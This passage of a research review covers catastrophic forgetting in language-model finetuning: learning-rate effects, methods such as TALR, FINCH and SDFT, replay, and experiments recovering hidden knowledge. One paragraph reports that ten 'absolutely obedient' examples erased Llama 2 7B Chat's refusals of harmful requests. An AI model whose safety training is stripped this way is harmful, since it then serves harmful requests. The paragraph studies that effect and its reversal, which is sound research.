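where *p* is the model's current probability for that token and τ is the median of the average losses of the examples in the batch. If τ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01, which is also the lowest weight allowed. The program recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model learns it.

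At a learning rate of 0.000005, TALR kept 12 more points of general capability than ordinary SFT but scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc. Lowering the learning rate preserved much more general capability. Ordinary SFT at 0.000001 scored 19 points above TALR at 0.000005 on the general tests and 0.8 points below it on MedCalc.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) checked whether low learning rates preserve old abilities only because the model learns less. They finetuned four 1-billion-parameter base models on chat answers and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher learning rates still led to lower scores on six multiple-choice tests.

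They also compared each finetuned model's internal states with the base model's. At a given layer, they found the main directions along which each model's states vary, then averaged the angles between the two models' directions. At equal training loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further from the base model's. Lengthening a single step increased the angle roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length reduced the loss by less.

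A step that overshoots the minimum can cause more drift per unit of improvement than a smaller step. Suppose the loss after a step of length α is (1 − α)² and the drift is α. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64, with 0.56 units of drift per unit of improvement. A step of 1.6 overshoots the minimum and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.36, with 2.5 units of drift per unit of improvement.

The largest safe step depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is ½sx², each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − ηs, so training overshoots when ηs is above 1 and diverges when it is above 2. Rofin and colleagues found that the loss curved more sharply late in pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate, and that models from this later stage forgot more when finetuned at a fixed learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, this forgetting jumped just as its developers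 began to lower the pretraining learning rate. A learning rate that is safe for one base model may therefore be too high for another.

The link to pretraining is still a correlation. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate, sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their change of training data interfered. They also matched the finetuning runs by training loss, so the results don't show which learning rate gives the best score on new examples.

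### When a low rate learns too little

MedCalc mostly requires a model to apply skills it already has, and most tokens in its training answers are easy for the models. Learning new facts is a harder case. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographical facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on questions about these authors, then the average change on HellaSwag, WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), IFEval and MMLU.

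| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also more than half of the learning on Qwen3-4B. TALR did no better, which makes sense because an invented author's name is a hard token that the model has to learn.

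FINCH is Prashant and colleagues' own method, and it changes the learning rate during training. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the forgetting in one step is at most about a constant times η√L, where L is the current training loss. FINCH keeps this product steady by setting

η = η_base/√L

up to a maximum of 0.00005, with L averaged over recent batches. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. The model therefore takes its shortest steps at the start, when the new material is most foreign to it.

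The results suggest that a low rate is most useful early in training. But Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT based on its score on the new task, so a fixed rate between the two in the table might have come closer to FINCH's results.

Longer training can make up for some of the learning lost at low rates. At the lowest rate, Gemma 3 4B needed about 12 passes through the data to reach its best score on MedCalc. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss. Lower finetuning rates also reduced forgetting in these models, but each further reduction helped less.

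### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested directly whether SFT needs on-policy text to avoid forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks: chemistry and tool use, both with data from the original self-distillation (SDFT) experiments, and multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. They measured retention on nine groups of prior capabilities. Six were MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MATH. The others were programming (HumanEval and MBPP), resisting attempts to get around safety training (WildJailbreak), and refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest).

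They tried seven learning rates for SFT, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, for a total of 21 settings. SDFT had 42 settings because they also tried two speeds for updating its teacher. They ran each setting with three random seeds, and every run made two passes through the data.

A tool-use example shows how much learning rate and batch size can matter. SFT scored 67.35% on the new task with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, and 66.32% with a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, a difference of one question out of the 97 in the test. But the second setting kept 9.27 more points on the six general benchmarks from the original SDFT experiments. It scored 69.9 instead of 40.1 on IFEval and 61.2 instead of 47.4 on HumanEval, while MMLU differed by only about a point.

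Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing a setting. Let ΔL be the new-task gain and ΔR the change in the average over the nine groups, which is negative if the model forgets. The first rule picks the setting with the largest

U = ΔL + ΔR

The second rule sets a limit ε on forgetting and picks the setting with the largest new-task gain, ΔL, among those whose loss of general capability, −ΔR, is at most ε. Suppose setting A gains 30 points on the new task and loses 1 point of general capability, while setting B gains 32 and loses 9. B has the higher new-task score. The first rule picks A because its net gain is 29 points, compared with 23 for B. The second rule also picks A if ε is 2 points, because B's loss exceeds that limit.

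The table shows what each rule selected. Pairs are gain, then loss, in percentage points.

| Task and method | Gain plus retention | Most gain, losing at most 2 | Most gain, losing at most 3 | New-task score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 / 2.8 |
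| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

SDFT and SFT performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. SDFT gained 2.4 points more on chemistry but lost 1.8 points more in retention, so their totals differ by only 0.6 points. Choosing the SFT run by chemistry score alone would have raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered retention by 7.1.

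Tool use is a milder case than the earlier example suggests. In the full search, SFT did best at a learning rate of 0.00002 with a batch size of 16, and that setting also retained most of the model's general capability, so looking only at the new-task score did no harm here. Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the original SDFT experiments, even when they ignored retention, and they don't know why.

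On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less than SFT. No SFT setting combined a large gain with a small loss, and when the loss was limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. Better tuning therefore doesn't always remove the advantage of on-policy training. The same pattern held for Qwen2.5-14B, where SDFT gained 24.6 points on the bar exam and lost 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3.

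### Which capabilities fell

Most of the loss was on tests where the model writes its answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points on average across the three tasks and both methods, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests where it picks from fixed options. After SFT on the bar exam at the setting chosen for gain plus retention, scores fell by 19 points on MATH and 23 on IFEval, but only 0.2 on MMLU. These scores alone can't show whether the model lost knowledge or the ability to express it.

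This pattern doesn't always hold. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B about the invented authors with ordinary SFT, MMLU fell by 19.6 points and IFEval by 9.4. With Llama 3 8B, MMLU fell by 3.6 points and IFEval by 21.7.

After SFT on chemistry, the average over the nine groups fell by only 1.4 points, but IFEval fell by 9.0 while programming rose by 5.8. This counts as mild forgetting under the gain-plus-retention rule, but might not seem mild to someone who needs a model to follow formatting instructions. The rule also weights one point on the new task the same as one point on the nine-group average, which not every user would do.

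### Cheaper ways to tune

Testing nine groups of capabilities for each of 21 settings takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training run itself. They tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none clearly separated the runs where the model forgot a great deal from the others. The angle between internal states that Rofin and colleagues measured might work better, since it needs only some sample text, but they didn't test it as a warning sign.

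Scores on most of the nine groups of tests rose and fell together, so Joshi and colleagues checked whether three groups could replace the full suite. They tried all 84 sets of three on the chemistry runs, and 23 led to the same choices as the full suite for both SFT and SDFT. They picked one of the 23, made up of MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, and it also led to the same choices as the full suite on tool use and the bar exam. Eleven of the 23 sets did not exactly match the full suite's choices on those two tasks, but none of them lowered U by more than 1.4 points.

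They also found a way to cut the number of training runs from 21 to four:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
2. If the model loses more than 2 points of prior capability, try the lower rates next. Otherwise, try the higher ones. Keep halving the range until no rates are left, which takes three runs for seven rates.
3. Take the best setting so far by U and try it with the next larger batch size. If that improves U, repeat the search at the new batch size. If not, stop.

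This procedure, applied afterwards to the completed runs, found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, it chose a setting 2.72 points of U below the best. The best SFT setting there loses 9.9 points, so a search that turns back at a loss of 2 points is likely to miss it.

Batch size mattered less than learning rate. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without causing more forgetting, probably because smaller batches allow more training steps. At higher rates, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and methods. A third pass through the data at a low rate helped slightly but didn't match the gains from a higher rate.

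### Repeating the comparison with reinforcement learning

Some of the largest losses in the case against outside text came from *Retaining by Doing*, which compared SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues repeated four of those comparisons using the released data. They ran SFT at the original learning rates with batches of 128, and again at lower rates with batches of 16 or 32. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the other tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

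| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Gentler settings removed 81% to 100% of the capability loss from SFT, and they also increased the gain on MMLU. SFT then preserved about as much capability as GRPO in the 8-billion-parameter model, but GRPO still preserved more in the smaller model.

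The original comparison favored GRPO in one respect, because SFT's learning rate was 10 or 20 times as high as the 0.000005 that GRPO used in these reruns. The reruns favor SFT instead, since they compare a gentler SFT run with GRPO at a single setting. They also leave out Countdown, the task on which GRPO had learned far more than SFT, because the released demonstrations contain no reasoning.

### Varying the source of the text separately

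Reinforcement learning and SFT differ in many ways besides who writes the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) removed most of these differences by training a small student model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and the experiments varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence separately. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B as the student and tested it on medical questions, science questions and Countdown.

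The average over seven general benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. Whether the training text came from the student or the teacher made little difference at either rate. In tests on Countdown with more closely spaced learning rates, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. The best average scores on the new tasks were also close, at 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

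Training on their own (on-policy) text did help students on a harder version of Countdown, although that advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

This is the cleanest evidence that learning rate can matter more than the source of the text, but it comes from students with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each teacher also belonged to the same model family as its student, so the teacher's text may have been more similar to the student's own output than GPT-4o's answers would be to a Qwen model's. The students were also trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single correct token used in SFT.

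### What remains of the on-policy explanation

In these experiments, SFT on outside text kept nearly all of a model's general capability in several settings, with gains close to those of on-policy methods. This shows that training on such text does not inevitably cause severe forgetting. Much of the gap in the earlier studies came from how the researchers set up SFT.

Joshi and colleagues' results still support the weaker claim that SDFT is less sensitive to learning rate than SFT. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks and usually did less damage when the rate was too high. This helps anyone who can't test many settings or doesn't know which capabilities will matter later. But SDFT also caused substantial forgetting at some settings that scored well on the new task, so models trained with it still need to be tested for lost capabilities. Joshi and colleagues estimate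 that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation as training with SFT.

Karan and colleagues found with their rewritten chemistry solutions that the source of the text can also matter when the training method stays the same. The theory from Lin and colleagues could reconcile this with the learning-rate results. A model assigns low probability to few of the tokens in text it wrote itself, so by their formula it should tolerate larger steps when trained on that text. Text from other sources would then lower the highest safe learning rate without making forgetting unavoidable. To test this, researchers could count the low-probability tokens in several datasets and find the learning rate at which each begins to cause forgetting.

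The explanation based on KL divergence is harder to rule out. A lower learning rate probably also keeps a model's outputs closer to the original's, so aggressive settings might cause forgetting by increasing KL divergence. Joshi and colleagues tracked changes in weights, not in output probabilities.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to LoRA. Lin and colleagues ran LoRA at the same very low rates as full finetuning, and it barely learned MedCalc, averaging 18.1% at the lowest rate compared with 53.4% for ordinary SFT. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so this wasn't a fair test. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less to testing each method only at its best rate for learning. In its experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, full finetuning generally gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting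 once the rate could vary. Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA, and they ran their full comparison of SFT and SDFT only on Qwen2.5 models.

None of these studies used a contrastive objective. The embedding models that scored zero on MMLU may have been trained at damaging learning rates, but their developers didn't publish runs at different rates that would test this. The advice to use small batches is also hard to apply to contrastive training, because larger batches tend to produce better embeddings.

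## The case that the knowledge survives but is harder to elicit

A lower benchmark score doesn't show whether a finetuned model has lost knowledge. The model may still hold the information in its weights but answer in the wrong form, or treat every input as an example of the new task. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a clear case of this in three models they had finetuned to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. When the input had nothing to do with food, the original models recognized this 98.8% of the time and the finetuned ones 22.6%. One finetuned model answered "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates, though it probably still had the information needed to recognize a greeting.

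Some finetuned models keep their multiple-choice scores while their written answers collapse, which suggests that the knowledge survives, but recovery experiments test this more directly. If old answers come back after a change of prompt, a little training on unrelated examples, or a simple edit to the weights, the knowledge must have survived, because none of these steps could have taught it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt was enough to restore lost capabilities.

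This reasoning works only if the recovery uses the finetuned weights alone. Restoring the original weights, or using the original model to guide the recovery, would bring back the old answers even if finetuning had erased them all. The simplest example is switching off a LoRA adapter, which restores the original weights. A failed recovery is harder to interpret, because the method may have been too weak.

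### Restoring the original style of text

In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an early recovery experiment. They finetuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on the Alpaca instructions for ten passes. They then trained copies saved at different points in the finetuning for one pass on about 40,000 web passages similar to the pretraining text. If finetuning had only made the model less used to ordinary text, this should have restored its scores.

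The extra text brought the early copies' scores on MMLU and ARC back to the base model's level or above it. After about four passes of finetuning for the 7B model, and two for the 13B model, the scores stayed below the base model's even with the extra text. Zhang and colleagues call the early phase pseudo forgetting and the later one actual forgetting. They suggest the later loss happened because the model was still memorizing more of the Alpaca answers and growing more confident in its choices.

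Web pages contain facts, so the restoring text could have retaught some of what the tests cover. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by choosing passages that Llama already predicted well. By the time of the late failures, the restored models predicted web text about as well as the base model, so unfamiliarity with the style no longer explained their lower scores. But the effects were small, with all the 7B model's MMLU scores between about 41% and 47%, and neither test required written answers.

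### Relearning how to answer

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test with invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people's birthdays, universities, employers and other details, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then finetuned it on data about 20,000 new people.

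Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved throughout its training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end. Because the biographies are invented, learning the answers in one half gives almost no help with the other. The model must therefore have kept nearly all of the facts even though it failed to give them.

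Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which suggests that these steps mostly undid it. Later steps changed the weights in different directions.

The recovery required half of the old questions, so it isn't an efficient repair, and the model's only knowledge was these biographies. But this experiment is the cleanest test described here of whether the facts remained in the model.

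Zheng and colleagues also recovered a behavior with far less data. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that turn it into an "absolutely obedient" assistant cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. Ten short refusals can't contain much of what the original model had learned about safety, even though that model wrote them. The test is a bigger problem, because a model that refused everything would also score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could again tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

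*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that such losses reverse so easily because finetuning usually shapes only the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change can disrupt the behavior and another can restore it.

### Recovery through an unrelated task

Models can also recover without any old examples. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) finetuned models that read both images and text on five tasks in a row: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures, and telling the time from clocks. After each task, they tested the models on eight general benchmarks, including ones on charts, documents, diagrams and science questions.

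The table shows results with all the weights trainable. The last column is Qwen2.5-VL's score on the bird task, which it trained on only once, at the start.

| After training on | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, general average | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, general average | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 70.0 | 93.5 |
| Counting | 62.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Medical images | 73.9 | 50.8 | 12.1 |
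| Text in pictures | 74.1 | 71.5 | 92.6 |
| Clocks | 65.5 | 60.4 | 92.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision lost 13.8 points on the general benchmarks after learning to count, then regained 11.2 of them after training on medical images. Its chart score rose from 63.8% to 77.9%, although medical images are unlikely to have retaught it to read charts.

Qwen2.5-VL's bird score fell to 0.2%, below the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 32 options, and then returned to 92.6% after training on text in pictures. The model had learned part of its bird skill during the first stage of the experiment, and the skill survived two further stages in which the model could hardly use it.

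Zhu and colleagues traced the loss to the form of the answers in the counting data, which all state a number of objects. Before learning to count, a model described a photo as showing knitted boots with orange soles. Afterward, it wrote that there were two boots, grey and orange. It still recognized the boots and their colors, but it answered a request for a description as if it were a counting question. After the medical training, it described the boots normally again.

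To measure this bias, Zhu and colleagues had the models write captions for 100 ordinary pictures. At each position, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, and averaged the results. General scores were lower when this average was higher (rank correlation −0.84). The bias rose after the counting task and fell again after the medical task.

Another experiment supports a causal link between the model's bias toward answering with numbers and its forgetting. Training LLaVA-OneVision's whole language model on counting alone raised its counting score by 16.3 points but lowered performance on the general benchmarks by 7.7. Training only the attention matrices raised the counting score by 15.2 points and lowered general performance by 0.2, and that bias stayed close to its original level. The model could learn to count without forgetting much, as long as the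 training didn't shift its answers toward numbers.

The results don't fully support VentureBeat's summary of the team's claim, which was that catastrophic forgetting isn't true memory loss. LLaVA-OneVision was still 2.5 points below its starting average after the medical task. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical answers introduced a separate bias, but a small permanent loss would produce the same result. Qwen2.5-VL's much larger drop may also be partly due to its learning rate, which was four times LLaVA-OneVision's.

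### How facts can disappear and return

Palit and colleagues got a model to recover old facts just by continuing the same finetuning that had hidden them. They first trained the model on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each question, such as what a person's home town was, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then finetuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

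Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of these facts.

Suppose, for example, that a person in group A comes from Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 5 and Denver, another town in A's half, a score of 3. Lyon, which is in B's half, has a score of 2. Finetuning first teaches the model that answers come from B's half, which might add 4 to the score of every town there. Lyon then scores 6, higher than Boston, but Boston still scores higher than Denver, so subtracting the 4 would restore the right answer. But if learning individual new facts has also lowered Boston's score to 2.5, subtracting the 4 would leave Denver with the highest score.

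Palit and colleagues subtracted the part of the change that group A's facts had in common from the model's actual scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They needed the original model to measure this shared change, but the partial recovery during training happened without it.

The shift reverses because a transformer rescales its internal state to a fixed length before predicting a token. If the shared shift has size *s* and the part of the state that identifies a particular fact has size σ, and the two are at right angles, then after rescaling the fact's own part has a relative size of

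σ / √(s² + σ²)

After rescaling, the fact's own part has size 1 if there is no shift, but only 0.32 if the shift is three times as large as that part. Early in finetuning, this weakening helps with the new facts, because what the model associates with each new person is still wrong. Once the model has learned the right associations, the shift weakens those too, so training shrinks it, which also recovers the old facts. In a simplified network without the rescaling step, the old facts never came back.

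Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. Some of the damage from aggressive settings may therefore be a temporary loss of access that appears only if the model is tested before it recovers.

Recovery was less reliable in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts, and the model recalled 87% of them before finetuning. When they finetuned it on random facts about invented people, recall of the old facts fell to 28% after 80 steps, then rose to 38% after 400. When they finetuned it on which companies make certain real products, recall fell to 73% and then 55%, without recovering. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

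### Repairs that use the original weights

To see whether OLMo still held the old facts, Palit and colleagues edited its weights. They subtracted each original matrix from its finetuned version to get the update, then used singular value decomposition to split the update into a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a singular value. From every update, they removed the rank-one matrix with the largest singular value. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this edit.

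| New facts | Step | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 → 77 | 3 → 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 → 70 | 90 → 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 → 88 | 46 → 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 → 79 | 100 → 66 |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also did more than undo part of the training. With real products, an edited model that knew 34% of the new facts recalled 88% of the old ones, while the unedited model recalled 73% at the point in ordinary training when it knew as many new facts.

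The edit is fairly good evidence that the facts survived but were hidden. It removes only about 15% of a typical update (measured by squared size), and it seems unlikely that one pattern per matrix could put back hundreds of separate facts if finetuning had erased them. The evidence is not strict proof, because the edit uses the original weights to find the pattern.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a method, DG-Hard, that removes the small patterns from the finetuning update instead of the largest. Abro and Tahir argue that training on small random batches leaves noise spread thinly over many patterns, while the new skill is concentrated in a few large ones. DG-Hard compares each singular value with the median for that matrix. For a square matrix, it keeps a pattern only if its singular value is more than about 2.86 times the median. With singular values of 9, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.8,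 the median is 1, so it keeps the first two patterns and discards the other three. It then adds the remaining update to the original weights. The repair takes minutes and needs no training data.

Abro and Tahir finetuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Qwen's score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions.

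On average, DG-Hard reversed 80.9% of each drop, and it brought that GSM8K score back to about 82%. It also kept 73.1% of the incidental gains on other benchmarks and 97.3% of the accuracy on the new task. A plain weighted average of the original and finetuned weights reversed almost as much of each drop (76.3%) but kept only 55.8% of the incidental gains.

These results show that the damage can often be separated from the new skill, but not that the finetuned model still had the lost abilities. In one Llama matrix, DG-Hard kept 30 patterns and discarded 3,042, so the repaired matrix is the original plus a small correction. This repair could therefore bring back a model's arithmetic even if finetuning had erased it. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that the method can discard useful changes if the new skill is spread over many small patterns.

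DG-Hard always keeps large patterns, so its results are not easy to reconcile with those from OLMo, where the largest pattern did most of the harm. The type of training may matter, since Abro and Tahir taught models to answer particular kinds of questions, while Palit and colleagues taught a smaller model a list of new facts. Running both edits on the same finetuned models would show whether the harm is in different places.

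### Asking the original model

SFT-as-Context, the method from Tang and colleagues, uses both the original and the finetuned model without changing their weights. The finetuned model answers the question first. The original model is then given the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and it writes the final reply.

The tests covered 19 pairs of models, most of them a popular mathematics or coding model and its original. After finetuning, general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points across 11 equally weighted measures. Two measures from the nutrition models, recognizing inputs unrelated to food and replying in the user's language, fell by more than 75 points each. Without those two, the average drop is 23.7 points, which is still large.

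| Test | Original | Finetuned | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation), coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

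Overall, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from finetuning and closed 94.2% of the gap in general scores. It can also solve problems that neither model solves alone. On one mathematics problem that required an answer in lowercase, the finetuned model found the solution but used a capital R, and the original model then rewrote it correctly.

This is a practical remedy for someone who can run two models for every question. But the general capability comes from the original model, so the results don't show whether it survived in the finetuned one. The two models don't have to be related. Tang and colleagues gave answers from a finetuned Qwen3-4B to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, and Gemini's average error on nutrition fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone.

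### Evidence of lasting loss

The strongest evidence that finetuning also destroys knowledge is the slow decline Palit and colleagues found after the recovery. The model's internal state for each old fact drifts in its own direction, towards the answers to similar new facts, and nothing in the training corrects this.

Preventing the shared shift doesn't stop this drift. In their simplified network, Palit and colleagues blocked the shift at every training step, which prevented the sudden collapse. But after 5,000 steps, the network recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. In OLMo, removing the largest pattern after 400 steps of training on invented people left recall at 70%, compared with 87% originally. Another method might recover more, so these figures don't measure exactly how much knowledge is gone. But together with the late results from Zhang and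 colleagues, they make it unlikely that all forgetting is a loss of access.

Hidden knowledge is the better explanation when scores collapse within a few hundred steps, when many unrelated abilities fail at once, or when the new data all have the same narrow form of answer. Qwen2.5-VL showed all three signs after finetuning on counting. Real loss is more likely after many passes through the data, and when scores decline gradually and stay low even after the model resumes answering in the right form. The choice of new answers also affects how scores fall. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves of the list, scores declined steadily, with no sudden collapse to reverse.

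A recovery test would be especially informative for the embedding models that scored zero on MMLU. It would retrain only the language-modeling head, using a small amount of ordinary text. If contrastive training had just rotated the models' final states, as in the earlier example with Paris and bananas, this should restore most of their scores. If the models could write fluently again but still scored no better than about chance, the loss would probably lie deeper in the network.

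## Whether the trade-off can be avoided: replay, adapters, penalties and weight averaging

A model that learns less usually forgets less, so a method can appear to prevent forgetting when it only slows learning. To check for this, researchers plot each training run as a point, with new-task gain on one axis and retained general capability on the other. Suppose run A gains 10 points on the new task and loses 1 point of general capability, B gains 20 and loses 3, C gains 18 and loses 6, and D gains 26 and loses 12. C is worse than B on both measures, so it is not on the frontier. A, B and D form the frontier, where runs that gain more also lose more.

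A new method that gains 10 points and loses 1 forgets far less than D, but ordinary training with A's settings already does as well. A method that gains 20 points and loses only 1 has moved the frontier. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with ordinary training at many settings. The new method and ordinary training should also get about the same number of runs, since some runs reach the frontier by luck.

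### How much old data replay needs

Finetuning forgets partly because its loss has no term for earlier abilities. Replay adds one. If a share *p* of the training examples comes from old or general data, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old

The largest set of measurements is in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. The researchers pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then finetuned them on 12 kinds of text with up to 5% of pretraining data mixed in. They stopped each run where the new-task loss on held-out text was lowest. A single formula predicted the loss on pretraining data after finetuning, with an average error of about 0.5%:

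L_after = L_before + A D^β / [(1 + Bp) N]^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens available, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay has the same effect on the middle term as a larger model.

For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.44, which cuts the middle term by about three quarters. The cut is about half for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, and 96% for mathematics exercises, which do not resemble it. Adding more old data to the mixture does not reduce the constant E, which is about 0.05. The researchers attribute this constant to the learning rate, which was higher during finetuning than at the end of pretraining.

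Replay hardly changed the new-task loss, and one run used only about 600,000 tokens of old text. But when a long run repeated a small pool of old text many times, the model began to memorize the pool, and replay gave less protection against forgetting. The study measured forgetting only as loss on general text, which can miss a decline in a particular skill.

Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for ordinary finetuning, then replaced some of the final training steps with steps on general web text. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss.

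In tests on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. The web tests used another paper's training settings, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed that gain. Replay also lengthens training, since a run that spends half its steps on old data needs twice as many steps to cover the same new examples. In the small models, replay stopped helping when pretraining had already included 75% of the target data.

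### Replay without the original data

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, but a language model can write its own substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this by sampling text from a frozen copy of the original model and adding a second loss on that text, multiplied by a strength λ. The second loss can be ordinary next-token prediction or the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's. On text written by the original model, the two differ only by a constant on average:

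average of −log P_new(x) = KL(P_original, P_new) + constant

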